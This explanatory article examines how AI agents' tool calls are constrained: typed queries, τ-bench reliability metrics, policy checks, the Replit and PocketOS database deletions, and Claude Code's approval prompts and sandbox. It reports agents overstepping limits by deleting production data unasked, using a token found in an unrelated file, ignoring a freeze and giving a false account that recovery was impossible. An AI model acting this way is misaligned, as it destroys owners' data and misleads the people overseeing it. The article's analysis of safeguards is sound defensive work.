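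Shorten, Pierse and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the database company Weaviate, tried a compromise in *Querying Databases with Function Calling*. They replaced the SQL string with typed arguments for the collection to search (Weaviate's counterpart to a table), a search phrase, filters, calculations and grouping. The schema lists the allowed collections, so the model can't invent one, and the tool has no argument for deleting anything. The tool also has no joins, which prevents the shop's double-counting but also rules out many legitimate questions.

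On 315 artificial questions, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced exactly the expected arguments 74.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for GPT-4o and 32.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. These models date from 2024 and an exact match is a strict standard, so the figures aren't comparable with those for SQL. The models chose the right collection far more reliably, 96.9% of the time for Claude. They were good at yes-or-no filters but often confused a filter on text with a search. If a manager asks for "cosy lamps", for example, typed arguments don't settle whether the model should filter on "cosy" as a recorded property or search for it in the descriptions.

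Enforcing the format barely helped either. GPT-4o scored 72.8% with structured output. Some of the other failures didn't involve arguments. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 54% of the questions without querying the database.

Queries that change data need a different kind of control, so Datasette Agent has a separate tool for them. In *datasette-agent 0.3a0*, Willison (2026) demonstrates the tool by telling the assistant that he saw four pelicans over the harbour. Before running the SQL statement, the program shows it to the user with the values it will insert, the table it affects and the permissions it requires, along with buttons for yes and no. The user's permissions still apply, so clicking yes can't authorise anything the user isn't allowed to do.

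A manager who can't read SQL may not be able to judge a change from the statement alone. The statements for "cancel the orders of customer 7" and "cancel order A-1042" look alike to such a manager, though the first also cancels the rug order. The shop's preview could run the change inside a transaction, list the affected orders and undo the change unless the manager approves. That takes more work to build, and for a large change the list may be too long to read.

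Willison's software also combines free reading with restricted writing. *Datasette Apps* (2026) describes small web applications that run inside Datasette. They can run any read-only SQL but can write only through stored queries that someone has set up for them. Datasette Agent can propose a query to store, but a person has to approve it first. The shop could likewise store a query that changes a delivery date and let the model fill in the order number and the new date. The managers could still ask questions freely but could make only the changes that someone had planned for.

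Developers can also switch the preview off. Datasette Agent's command-line version has an option that approves every write automatically. Willison named it `--unsafe`.

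## Customer-service agents: the same task repeated, and rules enforced in code

The shop's customer chat has to change data as well as read it, and its changes have to follow the shop's written rules on who gets a refund, until when, and what the customer must confirm first. The best-known test of this kind of work is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released in June 2024.

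### One conversation in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent using a second language model that plays the customer and a program that holds a database. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools. The retail version has 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. In the airline version, agents book, change and cancel flights under more complicated rules.

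The simulated customer follows an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task she is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell her that the return saves 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, and then return the bottle.

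After the conversation, which can take any course, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain both amounts. Like the multi-turn tasks on the Berkeley leaderboard, this allows many routes to the same result. The check also misses some broken rules. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm would still pass.

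### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its prompt, its retail score fell by only four points, so it had apparently been relying mostly on common sense on the retail tasks. Its airline score fell from 33% to 11%, because common sense isn't enough to work out an airline's baggage rules.

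Sierra published a successor, τ²-bench, in June 2025, and τ³-bench in March 2026. τ²-bench adds a telecom company whose customers also have tools, such as their phone settings. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 86% on its airline tasks.

τ³-bench adds voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Finding the right rule was therefore only part of the difficulty. More recently, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, put Qwen3.8 Max first on the banking tasks with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

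Flaws in the tasks cause some of the failures in these tests. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o conversations and found that typos or ambiguities in the task had caused four of the failures. With τ³-bench, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions in the older tasks, many of which Amazon and Anthropic had reported. As a result, scores from before and after March 2026 aren't strictly comparable.

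The simulated customer also makes mistakes. In one task it accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether the lamp had the required features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers do the same and that the agent should cope. That is fair when the customer doesn't know the shop's rules, but less fair when the simulator doesn't follow its own instruction, because the agent then loses the point for doing what the customer asked.

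### pass^k: the chance of succeeding every time

A score of 75% could come from an agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks, or from one that succeeds three times out of four on every task. To tell them apart, Yao and colleagues ran each task several times and introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k independent attempts. If an agent completes a task in c of n trials, the estimate is:

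```
pass^k = average over all tasks of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If the shop tests one task eight times and the agent succeeds six times, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21.

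Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, which would be right if 0.75 were the agent's true success rate. When the rate is estimated from a few trials, this method gives too high an answer on average. The formula with C(c, k) corrects this bias.

Programmers often use a looser measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the shop's example, pass@4 is 1, because any four of the eight trials include a success. Pass@k suits code, because a programmer can generate four versions, test them and keep the one that works. The shop can't cancel an order four times and keep the best result. If four customers make the same request, the chance that the agent serves all of them correctly is 21%.

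The shop should still expect about 25 failures in 100 such conversations, and pass^1 alone is enough to work that out. What pass^4 adds is whether the failures are predictable. Take two agents that each complete half of all attempts:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks | Always succeeds | Succeeds half the time |
| Other half | Never succeeds | Succeeds half the time |
| pass^1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
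| pass^4 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The shop can send agent A's difficult tasks to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. It can't safely leave any task to agent B, because seeing that agent complete a task once is very little evidence that it will do so again.

In 2024, GPT-4o averaged a 61% success rate on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have got some tasks right nearly every time.

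Newer models still score much lower when they have to succeed at the same task repeatedly. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports pass^4, the chance that a model succeeds at a task in all four attempts, on the τ²-bench airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and GPT 5.4 46%.

### A valid refund that the policy forbids

Suppose the shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery and declares a tool named `pay_refund`. On day 45, a customer asks for her 48 euros back, and the model returns `pay_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=48.00)`. The call parses and fits the schema, the order is hers, and the amount is right, but the shop's policy doesn't allow the refund. Schema validation would reject a malformed call, such as one with `amount="all of it"`, and strict mode would prevent the model from producing one, but neither checks the delivery date.

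The tool may not check the rules either. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the τ²-bench airline policy contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. The agent is supposed to check them.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counted the kinds of bad call that five Qwen models made in τ²-bench runs. Its checker stopped 1,702 calls, some of which had more than one fault. Most were well formed, but 551 didn't fit the agent's tools, nearly always because a telecom agent had tried to use the customer's own phone tools. The agent lacked authority for 572 calls, mostly because the customer hadn't confirmed the change or didn't own the booking or order. It had skipped a required earlier step in 411 and broken an outright prohibition in 313, such as the ban on cancelling certain tickets.

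*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found a similar pattern in 424 recorded τ²-bench conversations. Its program, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and then grade each conversation out of 100 against those rules.

| What AgentPex graded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument values come from the conversation | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
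| Rules about replies to the customer | 63.6 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Rules about the order of steps | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |

The agents almost never invented an argument, but they often ignored their instructions. The first row of the table only checks whether a value appeared earlier in the conversation, so a wrong value can pass. The low rate of invented arguments can therefore be consistent with the 2024 results, in which wrong arguments or wrong information accounted for 55% of GPT-4o's failures. In 2024, for instance, GPT-4o exchanged a customer's lamp for a real lamp from the shop's inventory that wasn't the one she had described.

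Claude broke at least one procedure in 48 of the 58 conversations where it got a perfect τ²-bench score. Its most common breach, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, was minor. It also did sums without the calculator tool, though in the example that Sharma and colleagues give (248 + 259 = 507) the answer was right. o4-mini committed a more serious breach, changing accounts seven times without first verifying who the customer was.

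All three models are now old, and the grader was a language model. People checked only 13 of the violations it reported, and all 13 were real.

### Trying out the calls in a simulation

One way to reduce errors is to let the agent rehearse. Gecko, which Zhang and colleagues released in February 2026, is a simulated set of tools for this purpose. A rehearsal goes like this:

1. A program checks the tool's name and the arguments against the schema.
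2. A helper model checks whether the values make sense. If a tool's description asks for a stock symbol, "Apple Inc." is a valid string but the tool needs "AAPL".
3. If the call passes, the helper model makes up a plausible response from the tool and updates a written summary of what has changed so far.
4. A judge model compares this summary with the user's request. If something is missing, it tells the agent what, and the agent starts again from the original state.
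5. Once the judge is satisfied, Gecko adds the successful plan to the prompt, and the agent does the task with the real tools.

For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues let the agent look things up in the benchmark's real database and simulated only the tools that change it. Average success on the retail and airline tasks rose for every model they tried:

| Model | Without Gecko | With Gecko |
|---|---|---|
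| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 87.9% |

On a set of Berkeley questions, Gecko caught every argument that broke the schema but only 63 to 71% of those that fit the schema but were wrong, depending on the helper model. The argument checks also contributed little to the improvement. On the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o scored 72.0% with the full system and 70.5% without the argument checks. Without the judge's feedback it scored 61.5%, about the same as with no rehearsal.

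Rehearsing tripled GPT-5-mini's token use on the airline tasks and raised its score from 57% to 65%. Gecko only gives advice, so the agent can still make a different call in the real run. The judge checks whether the user got what she wanted, so it may well approve the refund that the customer on day 45 wants. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the agents broke the policy with and without Gecko.

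### Checking the policy in code before the call runs

The shop can enforce its refund period with a few lines in the Python function that already checks ownership and shipping:

```python
if call.name == "pay_refund":
    days = (date.today() - order.delivered_on).days
    if days > 30:
        return ("error: the 30-day refund period has ended. "
                "Explain this to the customer.")
```

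If the rule is only in the prompt, the model has to recall it, find the delivery date and count the days correctly in every conversation. A check in code rejects any call that breaks the rule, even if the model gets one of those steps wrong.

Writing such checks by hand is slow when the policy is long. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn the τ²-bench policies into checks. The model matches each sentence of the policy to a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed", and to the tools it should apply to. An ordinary program then discards or repairs faulty rules. Once the agent is running, the checks take microseconds and don't query a model.

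The agent was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. It had the policy in its prompt both times, and the second time the checks as well:

| | Airline: prompt → with checks | Retail: prompt → with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| pass^1 | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| pass^4 | 21.2% → 34.4% | 24.6% → 22.8% |
| Succeeded without breaking a rule | 32.4% → 47.6% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

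Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate set of rules they wrote by hand, so the count didn't depend on the compiled checks. The rise in airline pass^4 was statistically significant, but the changes in pass^1 and in the retail scores could be due to chance. Airline success probably improved because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task. If the program blocks the call, the agent may still complete the task correctly.

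Airline violations fell partly because the agent made fewer changes, 116 with the checks compared with 353 without them. On the retail tasks it made nearly as many changes as before, so the lower violation rate there means it behaved better.

The starting figures depend on how strictly one reads the confirmation rule. If a customer says yes to two changes at once, the strict reading counts the second as unconfirmed. Under the lenient reading, the rates without checks are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the checks reduce them to 2.6% and 5.3%. The retail gain in the last row of the table almost disappears under the lenient reading.

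### How automatic rules go wrong

The model that wrote the rules made mistakes that would have stopped the agent from working. It turned an instruction to authenticate the customer at the start into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the customer had been authenticated. Other rules required the customer's approval to look up a flight. Yu and colleagues found structural faults like these in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. Their program can detect these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools.

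It can't detect a rule that runs without errors but misstates the policy. The telecom policy told agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should request it. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The shop could do the same with its saved messages before it turns on a new check.

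Even a sensible rule can block legitimate work. In a separate banking test with prompt injection, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. The checks cut the attacks' success rate from 46.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks without an attack also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. One user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, and the checks blocked the payment because the account number came only from the file, as an attacker's would have.

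Sankar and colleagues wrote their checks in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs, and people corrected the rules by hand. The five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the checks and none with them. The zero was guaranteed by design, because the study used the same rules to block calls and to count violations. A separate language model acting as a judge still found a violation in 5.6% of conversations with the checks, down from 9.7% without them.

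Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the program blocked a call without giving a reason, and to 70.9% when it named the broken rule and added a hint. The explanation helped four of the five models, but the largest model did worse with it.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

Kang and colleagues object that code can't check much of a real policy. They estimate that about two thirds of the τ²-bench airline requirements concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance or the customer agreed to the final price. A program that receives only the tool call can't check these, and one that searches the conversation for "yes" will miss the agreement of a customer who writes "go ahead".

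They therefore had a second model read the whole conversation before each change and approve or refuse it. They compared pass^4 on the airline tasks for this method, for the policy in the prompt alone, and for ToolGuard, an earlier system that generates checks in Python:

| Agent | Prompt alone | With code checks | With a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
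| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code checks hurt Sonnet because they blocked too much. On the 26 tasks that required a change, the share Sonnet completed in all four trials fell from 50% to 19%. Sonnet had already refused forbidden requests almost every time, so the checks had little to improve. A strong model may therefore gain less and lose more from automatically written checks than gemma did.

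The second model was better for all three agents, but Kang and colleagues designed it, and its six-point gain for Sonnet amounts to only three of the 50 tasks. Conversations also took 74% longer when Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method.

A second model can also make the same kind of mistake as the first. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review a sample of calls and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. In 30 of the 77 disagreements, the transcript showed that Claude had a plain fact wrong. Four times it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. Code should handle date arithmetic, so the shop has no reason to use a model to check whether day 45 comes after day 30.

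The shop can also use recorded data to answer some questions about the conversation. If its chat shows a button that reads "Cancel order A-1042 and refund 48 euros", the program can record the click instead of interpreting "go ahead". Sankar and colleagues handle confirmation this way. Each confirmation applies to one exact change, and the agent can use it only once.

Other rules are harder to enforce in code. The shop may want to pay a late refund if the lamp arrived broken and the customer was in hospital for a month. The program can't decide that from the dates in the database, so it should refuse the automatic refund and have the model pass the customer's explanation to a member of staff.

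## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

The shop's program can refuse a late refund because every refund goes through it. Coding agents often have a much broader tool, such as a terminal where they can run any command the developer could. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that builds and hosts apps, deleted a live database. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Both owners at first believed that much of their data was gone, but they got it back.

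### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the business-software community SaaStr, spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He was "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and leaving the code to the model. The Stack reports that the agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and according to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capitals. The agent later quoted his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", in an account reproduced by Bytebase, a database tools company. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, although Fortune (2025) describes it as a protective measure on the system. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

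On the eighth day, by Gizmodo's count, the agent ran destructive commands on the database, apparently after some queries had returned nothing. The commands erased 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit used a single database for development and for the live app, so the agent's ordinary work required permission to change that database. Lemkin hadn't realised that development and the live app shared it.

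The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin recovered the data. Fortune reported that he did so manually, while Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described it as a one-click restore.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Within days, Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and production, the live system that customers use. It also gave the agent access to the documentation on recovery and promised a chat-only mode, in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

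Replit now says the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

The Stack was sceptical of the whole story. Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and The Stack thought "production" was too grand a word for an app he had built so quickly. The details are therefore uncertain, but Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

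### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

The main source for the second case is Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the following day. His account goes like this:

1. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
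2. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway a request to delete a volume that held the production database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The deletion took nine seconds.
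5. The volume's backups disappeared as well, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane restored the old copy and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of the companies had no record of the customers standing at their counters. Stripe, the payment service, was still billing newer PocketOS customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

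Some news reports describe the task differently. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources" during "infrastructure optimisation". Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, says PocketOS allowed the agent to work with production-level access. Crane's post, which Business Today cites as its source, contains neither the command nor any such permission. Railway also says the agent found the token on the user's machine, so Crane's version is better supported. The difference matters because misunderstanding a request to delete things is a smaller mistake than deleting them unasked.

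Reports also disagree about whether all the data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. By then it was Sunday, about two days after the deletion. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* mentions this recovery but says a three-month gap remains, and Techzine also describes the data as not fully recoverable. These last two reports probably repeat the losses from Crane's first post. Crane had been furious with Railway and had contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success in restoring the data.

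Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says Railway stored the backups in the deleted volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site.

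Crane accuses Cursor of advertising guardrails against destructive commands that failed to stop this one. Several days later, Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

### The request had nothing wrong with its syntax

Crane and Railway both published the request. Without the address and the token, it is one line in GraphQL, a language for requests to an API, with the volume's ID shortened:

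```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The agent ran this from the command line, so two programs could have stopped it. Cursor could have refused to run the command, and Railway could have refused the request. The six questions from the shop's cancellation example give these answers for the request that reached Railway:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was a call needed? | No. Nobody had asked for a deletion |
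| Does it parse? | Yes |
| Does the tool exist? | Yes |
| Is it schema-valid? | Yes |
| Are the values right? | No. The ID was real, but it belonged to a volume with production data |
| Is the action permitted? | The token allowed it. Crane's written rules for the agent did not |

Strict mode and a retry loop that validates each call would therefore both have let this request through. SaaStr doesn't give the command that the Replit agent ran, but the database must have accepted it, because the records were deleted.

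Railway's server worked as designed. Abdelwahab explains that an authenticated request simply runs, because automated deployment scripts depend on that. A person who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes without that delay.

### Which measure would have been enough

Any one of several measures would have prevented each deletion or made it easy to reverse.

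| Measure | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Would have prevented it, but the agent would have needed another database to work in | Would have prevented it if the token had covered only domains |
| Separate environments | Would have prevented it | Already existed, but the token worked in both |
| Delayed deletion | Would not cover commands run inside a database | Would have made it easy to undo |
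| Separate backups | A rollback existed and Lemkin got his data back | A recent copy elsewhere would have shortened the disruption |
| Confirmation by a person | Would have prevented it if Lemkin had said no | Would have prevented it if Crane had said no |

For Replit, the simplest fix was to keep development and live data in separate databases, which the company chose to do. With that separation, the agent could have ignored all eleven warnings without affecting a live record. PocketOS already had separate environments, and its agent was working in the right one. The separation failed because a file contained a token that worked in every environment.

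Railway's project tokens can be limited to one environment, but that might not have prevented the deletion either. Crane needed his token for domains, and customers' domains presumably point to the production system, so a token limited to that environment could still have allowed the deletion of the production volume. Crane therefore wants tokens limited by operation as well, so that one made for domains can't be used for anything else.

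A 48-hour delay before deletion would have protected the database whatever the token allowed, because Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes and could have cancelled the deletion. Railway added the delay to the API that week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) begins, "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is the program the agent used to send the request).

The delay applies only to volumes. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with an SQL command asked for the same help that PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. Commands that run inside a database, as in the Replit case, need a different safeguard, such as read-only accounts.

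Backups limit the damage only if they survive the command that deletes the database. Railway still warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and tells customers to export the database separately. If Crane had kept a nightly export somewhere else, he would have been missing at most a day of bookings, instead of three months' worth, while he waited for Railway.

A confirmation step works only if a person has to answer it. Crane suggests confirming by text message, by email or by typing the volume's name. Typing the name is weak protection in an API, because an agent that can find the volume's ID can probably find its name too.

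Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own tool server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. He writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That could be true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent had a command line and a token on disk, and a safer server would not have stopped it from using them. The shop has the same problem if one of its developers runs a coding agent on a laptop that also holds the password for the payment company. The agent could then pay a refund on day 45 without calling the function that counts the days.

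### What the agents' confessions are worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this reply as strong evidence, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part.

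A model answers a question like Crane's the way it answers any other, by generating text that fits the conversation. By then the conversation would have contained the rules, the deletion and a user demanding an explanation, so an apology that goes through the rules one by one was a likely reply, whatever had caused the call. Another model given the same conversation, as though it had made the call itself, would probably write a similar confession.

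Some of what the agent wrote can be checked. Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's, and nobody disputes that the agent acted without being asked. But only the agent's reply supports its claim about guessing. The claim is plausible because it would explain why an agent working on staging deleted a production volume. The text and commands the agent produced before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes only the final command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* recommends skepticism for the same reason.

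There is more reason for doubt in the Replit case, because the agent said the data was unrecoverable and Lemkin then recovered it. SaaStr says the agent lied and tried to conceal what it had done, but also mentions that it had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, which would explain the false answer without any intention to deceive. The empty queries that supposedly triggered the deletion also seem to come from the agent's explanation, so they are uncertain too.

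Cheng and colleagues tested small models and found them poor at reporting whether they needed a tool. That is a much simpler question than why an agent deleted a database.

Lemkin's trust in the agent nearly did further harm, because it might have kept him from trying to restore his data. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent. After a deletion, the owner should ask the hosting company what data can be recovered and keep the agent away from the database in the meantime.

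### Bad judgement or too much access?

One could blame the model, because when the PocketOS agent met a minor obstacle in a test system, it searched for a credential that nobody had given it and used it to delete data permanently. A new employee who did this would be in serious trouble. Crane stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's best model and had put explicit safety rules in the project, so a cheap or badly instructed model isn't the explanation.

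Railway puts more weight on the customer's set-up, at least in Cooper's statement. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions. "Granted" is a little unfair to Crane, who had made the token for another purpose and didn't know how much it allowed. But PocketOS did leave the token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane's post discusses the failings of Cursor and Railway at length but gives little space to these two problems.

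An earlier accident on Railway supports the view that the infrastructure was dangerous with or without an agent. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to repair a database deleted the wrong volume with the same `volumeDelete` request. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes the deletion as the customer's own mistake and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard. So Railway knew about this difference before Crane's agent deleted the PocketOS volume.

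The two accidents aren't quite alike, though, because the customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, while Crane hadn't wanted any volume deleted. The model misjudged the situation, and better judgement would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS even with Railway's API as it was. It would also help where nobody has thought to restrict a token or add a delay.

Still, it is better to start by fixing the access. Nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the model's judgement that week, and Anthropic couldn't have guaranteed the result. Lemkin's eleven warnings and Crane's project rules were both attempts to improve the model's judgement with text, and neither blocked any commands. Railway, however, was able to add a delay to one endpoint within days, and that delay now also protects customers who make the mistake themselves.

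### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Similar reports have followed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, relays a July Reddit post in which a developer said that Claude Opus 5 had wiped all 22 tables of a live database by naming it as the disposable database in an otherwise ordinary command. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a since-deleted September post in which a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

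These reports don't show how often agents delete things they shouldn't, because none of them gives the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. One lost database would be a rate of one in 10,000 if agents had worked with access to live data 10,000 times that month, but one in ten million if there had been ten million such sessions.

Counts of incidents are unreliable as well. A developer who undoes an unwanted deletion in a minute has little reason to tell a journalist, and incident databases miss such cases because they depend on published reports. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for PocketOS, but that is a count of articles and doesn't measure how often such deletions happen. The machine-written entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still records "significant data loss", although Railway and Crane say the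 data was recovered.

The reports also cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people, because some incidents get far more attention than others. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, according to Leib, while the customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier got one reply. A fair comparison would need logs from companies such as Cursor and Railway, showing how many destructive commands people and agents each ran and how many of those the owner had wanted.

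## Approval prompts and automatic checks in coding agents

A confirmation prompt would have saved both databases if Lemkin and Crane had read it and said no. In the June 2023 discussion that Latent Space published, Simon Willison worried that people would click OK without reading, as they do with cookie banners. He also wanted developers to make actions reversible, so that a user could restore emails a model had wrongly deleted. He reserved human approval for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing your boss.

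Anthropic has since tried several ways of controlling what Claude Code, its coding agent, runs, and has published figures on how well they worked. The figures are Anthropic's own, for a product it sells, although it paid outside firms to run some of the tests.

### How often people say no

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code could originally read files freely by default but asked before changing a file or running a command. A few harmless commands, such as `echo`, ran without a prompt. Developers can also write permission rules that allow a command, forbid it or make Claude Code ask every time. These rules apply to all kinds of tools, including web requests and calls to MCP servers, according to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a third-party guide.

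Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them, set in within weeks. Users approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful developer will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, though they may have rejected many of those as a matter of taste, not safety. But many had stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and many users had a rule allowing any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything a shell command can.

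Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't explain why five out of six testers approved the command early on. Willison's worry looks justified, although the testers had nothing of their own to lose in somebody else's test environment, so they probably read less carefully than Crane would have read a request to delete his production volume.

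Experienced users auto-approve Claude Code's actions about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They watch the work as a whole instead of approving each step. This can catch an agent that gradually strays from its task over half an hour, but it wouldn't help much with a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

### Limiting what a command can reach

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach while it runs. The operating system enforces two limits:

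- The command can change files only in the project's folder.
- It can connect to the internet only through a separate program, which checks each address against an approved list and asks the user about new ones.

The sandbox's file and network limits also apply to any other program the command starts. Anthropic says both limits are necessary. An agent could send out private keys it had read if there were no network limit, and without the file limit it could change files that let it escape the sandbox. Commands inside the sandbox don't need approval, which cut approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, though Anthropic gives no sample size.

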